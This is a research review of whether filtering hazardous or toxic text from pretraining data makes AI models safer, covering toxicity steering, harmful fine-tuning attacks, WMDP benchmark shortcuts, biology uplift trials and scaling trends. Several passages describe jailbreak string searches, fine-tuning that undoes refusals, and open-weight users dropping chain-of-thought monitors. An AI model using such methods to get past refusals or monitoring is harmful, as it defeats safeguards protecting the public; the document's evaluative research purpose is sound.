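In a toy network that had to fit 12 features into four dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as its share of the training data grew. A less entangled feature should be easier to suppress without disturbing others. In the real models, simple classifiers applied to the internal activity were about one point more accurate at spotting toxic text when the model had been trained with 25 percent 4chan posts. The entanglement explanation also predicts that steering has milder side effects in the model trained on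 toxic text, but at the medium and strong settings the side effects were worse.

The evidence on deliberate attacks is weaker. The team ran an automatic search for strings of text that make a model comply with harmful requests, using 200 requests. Without steering, the attack succeeded 80 percent of the time against the clean model and 82 percent against the one trained on toxic text. With strong steering, the rates were 46 and 38.5 percent. If the outcomes are independent, two equally resistant models would differ by at least those 7.5 points about one time in eight.

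### Removing harmful text of every kind

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) filtered out a much wider range of harmful content, including violence, fraud, hacking and sexual content. Their models had 1.7 billion parameters. Classifiers scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), and the filtered model trained only on pages that scored 0.

The team trained the filtered and unfiltered models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and both then refused nearly all of them. The team then fine-tuned both models on school mathematics problems, which is known to make models refuse less often even though the problems have nothing to do with safety. After this, the unfiltered model complied with 38.8 percent of harmful requests, and the filtered model with 43.8 percent. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe text does not learn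 how to respond to it.

That five-point rise is small compared with the effect of adding new text. When the team rewrote the moderately harmful pages as careful explanations and put them back, compliance fell to 33.6 percent. Adding invented conversations in which an assistant refuses harmful requests lowered it to 25.1 percent, and adding lessons on why such requests are wrong lowered it to 20.0 percent. The team reached the lowest figure, 8.4 percent, by also inserting warning tags into harmful text during pretraining, which let them steer the finished model away from text it associated with the warning.

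In a follow-up at the same model size, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) introduced this extra text at the start of pretraining, 20 percent of the way through, 60 percent of the way through, or never. Straight after pretraining, the model trained only on safe pages was the least safe under ordinary sampling. This is weak evidence about filtering itself, because the other three models had all read examples of refusals and the comparison included no model trained on raw text.

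The follow-up also suggests that such broad filtering may reduce a model's general knowledge. The model trained only on safe pages correctly answered 6.0 percent of the questions in TriviaQA, a trivia quiz, while the model that received the rewritten pages from the start answered 12.7 percent. Pages about harmful events also contain history. For example, one page in the original corpus described postcards of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota, and the rewritten version presented this as a parent's explanation to a child. Averaged over seven tests, however, the two models' scores differed by only about one point.

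*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also relies on adding text, inserting synthetic documents into an existing training mixture to make a model better behaved. It notes that this does not obviously require filtering the rest of the mixture.

### The Deep Ignorance team's tests

These results seem to conflict with *Deep Ignorance*, where filtered models needed thousands of steps of further training to recover their biology scores. O'Brien and colleagues therefore attacked two models from *Safety Pretraining*: the unfiltered baseline and one trained on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. Both had already been trained to follow instructions.

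They fine-tuned the models for 1,218 steps on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers, then tested them on 250 other requests. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant on average, and versions of it with further safeguards did not consistently beat the unfiltered ones. It was also much more vulnerable when the prompt contained several examples of an assistant complying. Circuit-Breaking worked fairly well here, although further training had quickly undone it in the biology experiment. O'Brien and colleagues warn that the models are small and large ones may behave differently.

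### Knowledge and tendencies

O'Brien and colleagues explain the contrast by distinguishing knowledge from propensities. Knowledge means precise facts that a model can learn only from a small part of its corpus, such as which mutations let a certain virus spread through the air. A propensity is a tendency to respond in a certain style, such as rudely or by going along with harmful requests, and it requires no special facts.

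A filter can remove most of the documents that contain a precise fact, but it can't remove everything a model needs to be rude, because insults use ordinary words and grammar, and novels, news reports and court records are full of hostile people. Compliance is even harder to filter out, since a model learns to answer requests from every harmless example of someone answering one. The team calls this explanation speculation, and nobody has tested it by applying both kinds of filter to the same corpus.

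Some of the contrast may come from what the tests measure. The biology tests count correct answers, while most of the safety tests count how often the model complies. A model that agrees to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but gets everything wrong, would look safe on the biology tests and unsafe on the tests of compliance. For a developer worried about weapons, wrong answers are much less of a problem than correct ones.

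The explanation also needs two adjustments. First, filtering changes tendencies, since the filtered models in both toxicity experiments produced less toxic text until someone trained or steered them. Second, filtering can remove abilities that do not consist of precise facts. Lee and colleagues withheld Korean from a model, and Shilov and colleagues withheld Spanish. A language is a broad skill, but easily identified documents contain almost everything a model needs to learn one. Whether the relevant text can be separated from the rest may therefore matter more than whether it contains facts.

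Rathi and Radford think token removal made refusal training easier in their work on medicine because the model could refuse whatever looked unfamiliar. This shortcut doesn't work for toxicity, because a model trained on polite text has still seen most of the words in an insult, used in other ways.

Their measurements of recognition fit this account. Simple classifiers using the filtered models' internal activity identified medical words almost as well as those using the baseline's, and the gap shrank as the models grew. In the toxicity experiments, however, filtering made recognition worse.

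However, their document-filtered model responded badly to refusal training, even though its filter targeted knowledge. Deep Ignorance also filtered whole documents, but it never trained its models to refuse anything. Removing knowledge of a subject could therefore still make it harder to train good behaviour on that subject, at least when the filter removes whole documents.

### Image models with no unsafe training images

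Experiments on image generators show how a model can produce unwanted output without training on examples of it. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.2 billion parameters to produce images from written descriptions, varying the share of unsafe images in the training data. An automatic classifier called LlavaGuard identified unsafe images in nine categories, including violence, nudity, hate and self-harm. Each model produced 10,000 images, 9,000 of them from prompts designed to draw out unsafe content.

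| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe share of generated images |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Filtering helped, but removing every flagged image from the training data still left one output in six unsafe. Almost all of these unsafe outputs came from the adversarial prompts. On the 1,000 harmless prompts, about 1 percent of the images were unsafe regardless of the training data.

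Friedrich and colleagues argue that the filter missed far too few unsafe images to explain this floor. A majority of three additional judges flagged only 1.0 percent of the original clean set. The team also retrained the model on only those images that four different judges all considered safe, discarding another 14.7 percent of the supposedly clean images, and the floor fell only to 13.6 percent.

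The size of that remainder is weaker evidence than it seems, because small amounts of unsafe data have large effects. In the table, a 1.2 percent share of unsafe data adds 4 percentage points to the unsafe output, so a missed 1 percent could add about 3. The stricter filter lowered unsafe output by that amount, from 16.6 to 13.6 percent. Errors that the judges could detect therefore don't explain most of the floor.

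The first training sets consisted of AI-generated images, so the team also trained a model on 1.5 million real images from the web. That model's floor was higher, at 23.1 percent. Only LlavaGuard had checked the real images, so unsafe images it missed may account for a larger share of that figure.

Another possible source is the text encoder, which turns a written prompt into numbers for the image model. The team used a ready-made encoder without retraining it, so it could have introduced unsafe concepts. The floor was 14.7 percent with a common encoder called CLIP and 9.6 percent with a version of CLIP trained to forget unsafe content. The encoder therefore contributes, but Friedrich and colleagues think much of the rest comes from the image model's ability to combine harmless elements into unsafe scenes. For example, it could combine a knife, a person and a red liquid into a violent picture.

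The effect of filtering also differed between kinds of content, as the distinction between knowledge and tendencies would suggest. The amount of nudity and sexual content that models produced closely tracked the share of unsafe images in their training data, and a model has to see such content to draw it well. The amount of hateful and self-harm imagery was not significantly related to that share. Whether a scene is humiliating often depends on how its parts fit together, and each part can appear in harmless pictures.

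## What the tests can and cannot show about danger

Filtered models score worse than their baselines on tests of the removed subject. To infer from this that they are less useful to someone seeking a weapon, a developer must assume that the scores measure knowledge, and that a would-be attacker lacks that kind of knowledge and would benefit from getting it.

### Shortcuts in WMDP

A model can answer many of the WMDP biology questions correctly without knowing the biology. For example, choosing the longest option gives the right answer 46 percent of the time. In one question about what an influenza enzyme does, the correct option is the longest of the four.

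O'Brien and colleagues built their stricter 868-question test by removing the 405 questions that three language models all answered correctly from the options alone. They chose Llama 3.3 70B as one of the models because its training data reportedly ended in December 2023, before WMDP's release in March 2024, so it was unlikely to have memorised the answers. If the models' correct answers had been independent, all three would be expected to get only about 179 of the same questions right, so they must have been using many of the same clues.

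The three models scored between 50 and 55 percent in total, which implies that they guessed between 27 and 34 percent of the remaining 868 questions correctly. The filtered models, which saw the questions as well as the options, scored about 34 and 35 percent, about the same as the best guesser. Shortcuts could therefore explain much of the filtered models' margin above chance, although the guessers were larger and may have been better at spotting clues.

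O'Brien and colleagues also give scores for the guessable questions. They are percentages, and differ slightly from those on the model card.

| Questions | Baseline | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.79 | 39.91 | 41.16 |
| The 405 guessable ones | 73.33 | 49.14 | 56.79 |
| The other 868 | 43.20 | 34.68 | 33.87 |

Surprisingly, filtering lowered scores most on the questions that models can guess. The strong filter lowered scores by 24 points on those questions and by 8.5 points on the rest. The three guessing models probably used some knowledge of biology as well as clues in the wording. If only one of four options is a true statement about influenza, a model that knows about influenza can pick it without seeing the question. The 405 questions therefore probably include a good deal of easy biology that the baseline had learned and the filtered models had not.

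The model trained with the strong filter keeps 54 percent of the baseline's above-chance performance on the full test and 53 percent on the 868 questions left after removing the guessable ones. Removing them makes the scores easier to interpret but hardly changes the estimate of how much the strong filter removed. For the weak filter, the share falls from 58 to 49 percent.

### Why multiple-choice and cloze scores disagree

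For the cloze test, which hides the options from the model, O'Brien and colleagues used OpenAI's o3 to remove only the questions that make no sense without the options. Many guessable questions therefore remain, and the test is not a subset of the 868 questions.

Partial knowledge raises a model's score more on a multiple-choice test than on a cloze test. A model that could rule out one wrong option on every multiple-choice question and then picked randomly among the other three would average 33 percent, close to the filtered models' scores. On a cloze test, the model has to assign the exact wording of the right answer a higher probability than the wording of each wrong answer. A model that has learned a fact may still fail because it would have phrased the answer differently.

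Cloze scores are therefore closer to chance even for models that know the subject. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 47 points above chance on the full multiple-choice test but only 21 points above it on the cloze test. The Deep Ignorance baseline falls from 28 points above chance to 11. The filtered models scored 24.44 and 26.77 percent on the cloze test, below the roughly 31 or 32 percent they would have scored if their margins above chance had shrunk in the same proportion.

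The harder format alone therefore doesn't seem to explain why the filtered models score at chance. More likely, they earned many of their multiple-choice points by elimination and could recall few of the answers. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the two margins shrink in a fixed proportion and is based on only two models.

### Four levels of testing

Recalling facts is only part of what makes a model useful. Experimenters can test a model at four levels:

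- **Text prediction:** how probable the model finds real text on the subject.
- **Recalled facts:** whether it picks or prefers the right answer to an exam question.
- **Free answers:** whether it can write a correct and usable answer in its own words.
- **Tasks with tools:** whether it can carry out a long piece of work with search and software, correcting mistakes along the way.

Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at the next. A model that knows the vocabulary of virology can predict virology papers fairly well but still fail an exam. It can also pass the exam and give poor advice.

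The table shows which levels the main text experiments tested on the subject they had removed.

| Experiment | Removed subject | Text prediction | Recalled facts | Free answers | Tasks with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Hazardous biology | No | Yes | No | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Weapons text | No | Yes | No | No |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
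| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | Yes | No | No | No |
| Roland and colleagues | Virology and three others | Yes | No | No | No |

Glarou and Jaggi only partly tested recall of facts, because they measured the loss on correct answers to exam questions without comparing it with the loss on wrong answers. A model that became more familiar with medical language might assign a higher probability to both.

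The protein models don't fit this scale well. Predicting which mutations damage a protein is closer to laboratory work than answering exam questions is, but the models only ranked mutations that laboratories had already measured.

The evidence is weakest on the most important question, which is how much filtering reduces danger. The two experiments that removed hazardous text tested only recall of facts, and in one of them, at Anthropic, even the baseline scored close to chance. The only test of free-form answers used common health questions and models with 1.8 billion parameters. None of these experiments gave a filtered model and its baseline a long task with tools. The open-book test in Deep Ignorance came closest, but it supplied the passage that contained the answer.

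O'Brien and colleagues also warn that their attacks show only a lower limit on how badly a model could behave, since a better attack might elicit worse behavior.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists as a further open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge from harmless text that a filter correctly keeps. An exam on single facts would be a poor test of this, because a model might fail to recall a fact in one step but work it out from general biology when given time and a search tool.

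### Why recovery figures differ so widely

Published figures for how much further training it takes to undo a filter differ by a factor of nearly two thousand. The last column compares the amount of fine-tuning text on the removed subject with the amount of pretraining text.

| Experiment | Parameters | Measure of recovery | Tokens needed | Share of pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | Loss on PubMed papers | 0.10 million | 0.0005% |
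| Shilov and colleagues, weak filter | 254 million | Loss on Wikipedia biology articles | 85 million | 2.3% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, strong filter | 6.9 billion | Score on 868 multiple-choice questions | About 190 million | 0.03% |

The 190-million-token figure for Deep Ignorance is the point at which a released checkpoint had caught up with the baseline. The full attack used 305 million tokens.

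Part of the difference comes from what the experimenters measured, since learning the style of medical papers helps a model more with text prediction than with an exam. But this can't explain all of it, because the first two experiments both measured text prediction and their results still differ by a factor of 850.

Differences between the baselines probably explain much of that gap. The Wikipedia baseline had trained on the same kind of article that the test used, so the filtered model started far behind it. Research papers were relatively unfamiliar even to the medical baseline, so its filtered counterpart started much closer to it.

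The baseline matters for exam scores too. If O'Brien and colleagues had trained their baseline model until it matched Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the fine-tuned model would still have scored far below it.

The effect of model size depends on whether recovery is measured in tokens or as a share of pretraining. Glarou and Jaggi's smallest and largest models needed nearly the same number of tokens to recover, but the largest had trained on about nine times as much text. As a share of pretraining, the largest model's recovery took about one twelfth as much as the smallest's.

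None of these figures shows how much training would make a model dangerous, because they all use the unfiltered baseline as the target. A small baseline may be no help to an attacker. If the baseline is highly capable, a filtered model might become dangerous long before matching it.

### From exam scores to laboratory work

"Uplift" is how much better people do a task with a model than without one. Two studies from February 2026 measured uplift for novices in biology, using models of the same generation, and got very different results.

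In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested people on biology tasks done on a computer. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, sometimes with language models and sometimes with only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, did longer tasks under one condition or the other. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent without models to over 17 percent with them. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose by a factor of about three and a half.

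On a test of practical virology problems, novices with models scored 27.7 percent, novices without them 5.1 percent, and experts without them 22.2 percent. The models alone often scored higher than novices using them. On one of the eight sets of tasks, both groups of novices received the key research paper, and those with models had no clear advantage (53.4 percent with them and 58.2 percent without). Zhang and colleagues suspect that novices who had the paper had much less need for a model, but they had also accidentally left out part of the instructions for that set.

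The other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in a real laboratory. Its 153 participants had little laboratory experience and worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use leading models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models' safety classifiers were off. The tasks were a harmless stand-in for building a virus from its genetic sequence, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used a model.

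The main outcome was whether a person completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five without them (6.6 percent). The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8 percent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without. A difference that large would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

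The trial is good evidence against a very large effect, but not against a modest one. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the main results, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be.

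Experts had expected more from the models because of their strong test scores. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI's o3, one of the models available in the trial, had outperformed 94 percent of experts at solving problems in virology laboratory work. In a survey that Hong and colleagues cite, specialists and skilled forecasters predicted that 27 percent of people with models would complete the core tasks, compared with 12 percent of those without.

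### Why the models helped so little

One explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people get from practice and watching others. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues also point out that experts write the questions in biology tests, using technical terms, while a novice may not know what to ask and may not notice a wrong answer.

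Another explanation is that the models often gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' conversations and found frequent errors, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. They also found that models from 2026 give more accurate advice, so a repeat of the trial with current models could turn out differently.

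Some biosecurity researchers also doubt that inexperience offers much protection. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives this view some support, since more than half of the novices without models learned to grow cells, which the trial's designers had expected to be hard. But very few people in either group completed all three core tasks.

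How much filtering helps depends on which explanation is right. If practical skill is the main obstacle, removing facts from a model takes away little real help, but if wrong advice is the main obstacle, facts matter a great deal, and filtering them out could keep a model as unreliable on the subject as the models of 2025 were. Neither study tested this, because neither used a filtered model.

### What people can do without the model

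A low WMDP score also doesn't show whether an attacker could easily find the missing facts elsewhere. Researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights tried to account for this in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). People with only basic training in the relevant science wrote attack plans using either a model or an ordinary search engine. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

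Some plans written with the model contained instructions as good as an expert teacher's, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material advantage over public tools only for radiological weapons. Expert-quality text therefore isn't enough to show that a model adds much to what people can already find.

For a model with downloadable weights, the relevant comparison may be with other downloadable models. Before releasing its model Beam, the company Reflection ran a small trial to test whether it helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3, an existing model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the result was not statistically significant and that the trial covered only one pathogen. Reflection's laboratory trials are still at an early stage.

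How much a filter reduces danger also depends on who is using the model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, argues that lone attackers mostly gain information and help with problems but are still limited by practical skill, while organised groups can combine the information with skills and equipment they already have. It recommends measuring information gathering, planning, troubleshooting, laboratory work and recovery from failure separately. WMDP mostly covers information gathering, so a filter that lowers WMDP scores might make a large difference to one kind of attacker and very little to another.

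### The case for proxies

Direct tests of weapons work are often impossible or irresponsible. Bengio and colleagues explain that running or publishing them may break national security laws or international treaties, and that sharing the results may be harmful. Researchers therefore often use harmless stand-ins, even in laboratory trials.

Testing a model with exam questions also takes much less work than running a trial. Participants in the laboratory trial spent a total of about 22,600 hours on it, while a computer can run WMDP on a new model without any participants. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running randomised trials every six months to check whether test scores predict real help. It says the main obstacle is a shortage of skilled staff, more than money. It also warns that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the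 effects of models in the real world.

A trial of filtering itself would need a very large number of people. Suppose 5.2 percent of novices complete the core tasks with an unfiltered model and 2.6 percent do with a filtered one. The trial would need about 870 people in each group to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. Deep Ignorance compared several filters, and testing each one this way would be impractical.

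Proxies are well suited to comparing a filtered model with its baseline, because both models answer the same questions and so many of the test's flaws affect both. Because WMDP is public, other researchers can also repeat the measurements and look for faults, as O'Brien and colleagues did when they found the shortcuts. However, published questions can end up in later models' training data and raise those models' scores.

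Researchers could test filtering more directly by measuring novices' progress on a single harmless laboratory task. If a filter lowered the success rate at growing cells from 68.8 to 55.3 percent, about 200 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference. But the unfiltered model would have to be good enough to help novices. The Deep Ignorance models are poor candidates because they do not follow instructions.

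## How the effect changes with model size

A model that could help a novice in the laboratory would probably have to be larger than the Deep Ignorance models, and leading chatbots are larger still. Whether filtering would work on these larger models depends on how its effect changes with size. Three groups trained filtered and unfiltered models at a range of sizes, and in each series the filtered models fell further behind the unfiltered ones on the removed subject as model size increased.

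| Experiment | Parameters | Training data as models grow | Gap on the removed subject | Share of pretraining needed to undo the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford, medical text | 61 million to 1.8 billion | Grows | Slowdown rises, to about 30 for document filtering and thousands for token removal | Falls |
| Roland and colleagues, three subjects | 50 million to 5 billion | Grows | Compute ratio falls from 0.665 to 0.419 | Not measured |
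| Maiwald and colleagues, viral proteins | 8 million to 3 billion | Fixed at 315 billion tokens | Extra loss rises from 0.006 to 0.173 nats | Rises |

### Why the gap grows

The gap grows because the baseline improves faster on the removed subject than the filtered model does. Roland and colleagues speculate that this happens because a small model mostly learns generic things, such as grammar and common phrases. It can learn these from any text, so removing nuclear physics papers barely worsens its predictions, even on nuclear physics papers. A larger model has already learned the generic patterns, and more of its improvement comes from knowledge specific to the subject, which the filtered model can't get from the remaining text.

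The protein results fit this account, since removing viral sequences from the training data barely hurt the smallest model. Longer training had a similar effect to larger size. At 650 million parameters, the extra loss on viral sequences caused by the widest filter grew from 0.058 nats after 25,000 training steps to 0.147 after 150,000. Over the last 50,000 steps, the baseline's loss on viral sequences fell by 0.037 nats, while the filtered model's fell by only 0.010.

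The three trends are less alike than they look, because the gap is measured in compute in the text experiments and in loss in the protein experiment. Loss falls more slowly as compute grows, so even a constant difference in loss produces a growing slowdown. For example, with the same invented exponent of −0.05 as before, if filtering always raises the loss by 0.3, the slowdown is 6.7 for a baseline with a loss of 3.0 and 9.6 for a better baseline with a loss of 2.5.

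Glarou and Jaggi's medical models come close to this case. Filtering raised their loss on medical questions by 1.39 at 113 million parameters and by 1.27 at 1.03 billion, so the difference did not grow. The protein series is therefore the clearest evidence that the difference in loss can widen. A growing slowdown still matters, because a larger share of the model's training compute then brings no benefit on the removed subject.

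### Larger filtered models still improve

The gap is the difference between a filtered model and a baseline of the same size. Because the baselines improve with size, the gap can widen even when larger filtered models know more about the removed subject than smaller ones. In the protein series, viral loss fell with size in the filtered models too, but more slowly than in the baselines.

The figures from Roland and colleagues show how large the absolute improvement can be. Their smallest filtered model predicted the removed subjects as well as its baseline did 66.5 percent of the way through training, and their largest did as well as its baseline 41.9 percent of the way through. But the largest baseline trained with about 10,000 times as much compute as the smallest, so at the 41.9 percent point it had still used about 6,500 times as much as the smallest had at 66.5 percent.

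The power laws for medical text lead to the same conclusion. If the baseline's loss falls with exponent α and the filtered model's with a smaller exponent β, an unfiltered model that matches a filtered one of compute C has

equivalent unfiltered compute = C / slowdown ∝ C^(β/α)

If β is 80 percent of α, ten times as much compute multiplies the slowdown by 1.6 but also multiplies the equivalent unfiltered compute by 6.3. More compute would make the filtered model worse in absolute terms only if β were negative, and none of the three groups found that.

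For safety, a filtered model's absolute level of ability matters more than its gap from an unfiltered model. If unfiltered models become dangerous at some level of ability, a filtered model would eventually reach that level too. A slowdown of 30 means that it would need 30 times as much compute to get there, if text prediction is a fair guide to ability. The largest filtered model in the GRAM paper was behind by a factor of only about 2.4, although its corpus probably still contained a lot of related text.

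### Do larger models take more data to retrain?

The effect of model size on recovery went in opposite directions in the medical and protein experiments. In the medical experiments, Rathi and Radford found that an attacker needed a smaller share of the pretraining compute to undo a filter in larger models. In the protein experiments, Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a larger share of the pretraining tokens to recover, and they point out the contradiction. They had expected larger models to recover from fewer tokens. Larger models improved more with each step of fine-tuning, but they started further behind, which more than cancelled this advantage.

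The training schedules could explain the disagreement about shares. The medical models trained on text in proportion to their size, so the largest had about 30 times as much as the smallest. If every model had needed the same number of medical tokens to recover, the share would have fallen thirtyfold even though all the models were equally hard to retrain. The protein models all trained on 315 billion tokens, so their share could rise only if they needed more tokens to recover.

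The effect of the schedule can easily be checked by recalculating the protein results. The table below covers the model trained with the widest filter, tested on viruses of bacteria and unclassified viruses. The token counts follow from the published compute figures. The last column divides these counts by the size of a hypothetical corpus with 20 tokens per parameter.

| Parameters | Tokens to recover (billions) | Share of the actual corpus | Share of a corpus that grows with size |
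|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.26 to 0.39 | 0.08 to 0.12% | 9 to 13% |
| 650 million | 0.92 to 1.05 | 0.29 to 0.33% | 7 to 8% |
| 3 billion | 0.79 to 1.31 | 0.25 to 0.42% | 1.3 to 2.2% |

If the corpus grows with model size, the rise becomes a fall. The last column is only an illustration, because models trained on so much less data would have had different gaps to close. But it shows the schedule alone could reverse the trend.

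The rise from 650 million to 3 billion parameters is uncertain, since the two ranges of tokens in the table overlap. The compute figures don't overlap, but that is because each token takes about four times as much computation in the larger model. The rise is clearer on mutation effects, where the 650-million-parameter model recovered between 500 and 1,000 steps and the 3-billion-parameter model between 1,000 and 1,500.

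The schedule can't explain why model size affected the token counts of the medical and protein models differently. Glarou and Jaggi's medical models needed between 0.10 and 0.13 million tokens at every size, while the largest protein model needed at least six times as many as the smallest. The GRAM experiments are evidence against attributing this to the difference between proteins and text, because they show that larger text models can need more tokens too. Half a million tokens on each subject brought the text model with 50 million parameters slightly past its baseline, left the one with 100 million slightly short, and hardly changed the one with 5 billion.

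The difference more likely comes from how recovery was measured. In both the GRAM and the protein experiments, the test data was the same kind as the removed data, and the baseline had trained on that kind of data. In the medical experiments, a filtered model could catch up largely by learning the style of research papers, which may take about the same amount of text whatever the model's size.

Maiwald and colleagues' explanation, a larger initial gap, is probably incomplete as well. At 650 million parameters, the widest filter did by far the most damage on human-infecting viruses, yet fine-tuning repaired it within 500 steps. On viruses of bacteria and unclassified viruses, the damage was several times smaller but took at least 3,500 steps to repair. Retroviruses dominate the human-infecting group and may be easy to learn. When the team left them out of both the fine-tuning and the test,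 recovery on the remaining human-infecting viruses took at most 500 steps for the two smallest models, up to 1,500 at 150 million parameters and up to 2,000 at 650 million.

The absolute figures matter more for security than the relative ones, because an attacker has to pay for the data and computing regardless of what the developer spent. Each token takes more computing to process in a larger model, so if the token count stays flat or rises with model size, the attack needs more computing. Anthropic writes in its summary of the GRAM work for general readers that bypassing the protection became relatively harder and more expensive as models grew. This is true only of the attack the researchers tried, which used a fixed half-million tokens per subject.

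### How the trend could reverse

Rathi and Radford suggest that filtering may work better as models grow, up to a certain size, and then start to fail. A very capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few documents that the filter misses, or from a few examples that a search tool retrieves. Casper and colleagues also say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more thorough filtering. They add that a developer may not notice that a filter is ineffective until the end of a long training run, and might then have to retrain the model from scratch.

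A filter that misses a fixed share of dangerous text also lets more of it through as the corpus grows. Suppose one token in a thousand concerns a dangerous subject and a filter misses 2 percent of those tokens. A corpus of 550 billion tokens, the size used in Deep Ignorance, would then retain 11 million dangerous tokens. A corpus of 10 trillion would retain 200 million, slightly more than the roughly 190 million tokens of biology papers that attackers used to bring the Deep Ignorance model back to its baseline on multiple-choice questions. The comparison is loose because those papers closely matched the test and came at the end of training, while missed documents would be scattered throughout.

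GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, was trained on English web pages, some of which contained a little French, such as a quoted sentence. Radford and colleagues found that it had learned some basic French from these fragments.

A model could also infer the missing facts from text that the filter rightly keeps. The protein experiment gives some evidence that larger models do this better. Leaving the non-viral relatives of viral proteins in the corpus offset 14 percent of the increase in loss on viral proteins at 150 million parameters, 22 percent at 650 million and a third at 3 billion. The remaining increase still grew with model size, from 0.074 nats at 150 million parameters to 0.173 at 3 billion.

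Other results are evidence against a reversal, at least at these sizes. In the GRAM experiments, the leftover text on the removed subjects presumably grew about a hundredfold along with the corpus, yet the filtered models still fell further behind. From 2 to 5 billion parameters, though, the compute ratio fell only from 0.427 to 0.419, and one run at each of those sizes is too few to show whether the trend was levelling off.

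None of this directly tests the effect of documents the filter misses. When Roland and colleagues hid half of the labels, the filter lost most of its effect, but they tried this only at 400 million parameters. Repeating the experiment at several sizes, with a much smaller share of documents missed, would show whether missed documents do more harm in larger models.

Rathi and Radford argue that filtering would remain useful even if the trend reversed. A model without ready knowledge of a subject would have to work through a dangerous request at length in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. A classifier monitoring this text would have much more evidence than the request alone, so it would be harder for users to trick.

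This is a reasonable answer to the worry about inference, but it doesn't cover knowledge learned from documents the filter missed. A model that picked up the facts during pretraining could state them without visible reasoning. The argument also requires a monitor, which users of downloadable models can leave out.

### Quality filters and very large models

Developers filter web text mostly to improve its quality, by removing spam, repetition and pages with little content. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) suggests that this may stop helping very large models. The study used a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and five filtered versions of that sample. The mildest filter kept about half of the text and the strictest kept 2.1 percent.

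They then trained models of different sizes on each version, repeating the text many times if that helped. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered text eventually gave a lower loss than any filtered version. A model with 15 million parameters did better on four of the five filtered versions than on the unfiltered text, however long it trained.

Mohri and colleagues found that a model with 330 million parameters usually performed better when they added web pages with the words in random order to its training data. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" near "Paris", which may be enough for the model to learn the connection.

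With larger samples of text, it took far more computation before training on unfiltered text gave better results than training on filtered text. Mohri and colleagues trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on up to 10 billion tokens. They predict from these runs that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their archive would outperform training on a standard filtered version at around 10³⁰ operations. That is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs, so quality filters remain worthwhile for now.

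The finding has only a limited bearing on how much a model loses from hazard filtering. Large models can, surprisingly, use text that the designers of quality filters consider useless, whereas hazard filters remove text because a model could use it. The finding does apply to the value of the harmless pages that a hazard filter discards by mistake. In Deep Ignorance, other text replaced those pages, so the model trained for just as long. A developer with plenty of compute who has already used all the available text would have no new text to replace them, so the model would lose more from the same mistakes.

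General ability would probably still fall only slightly. The keyword filter in Deep Ignorance removed 8.42 percent of the web documents, while the standard quality filter in the prediction removes 87 percent of the tokens. Ability in the sciences close to weapons research could fall much more, because wrongly removed pages are concentrated there. Mohri and colleagues measured loss on general web, educational and synthetic text, and that measurement would hardly change if ability in those sciences fell.

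Giving up quality filters would also make hazard filtering harder. A developer who now keeps 2.1 percent of the archive would have to search nearly 50 times as much text for dangerous material, and most of that text would be messier than the pages researchers have used to test their classifiers.

### The largest matched pair

Among the experiments on hazardous text that state a size, Deep Ignorance has the largest matched pair of models, at 6.9 billion parameters each. The GRAM paper has the longest series of model sizes, which ends at 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues say they have not verified that their trends continue in leading models.

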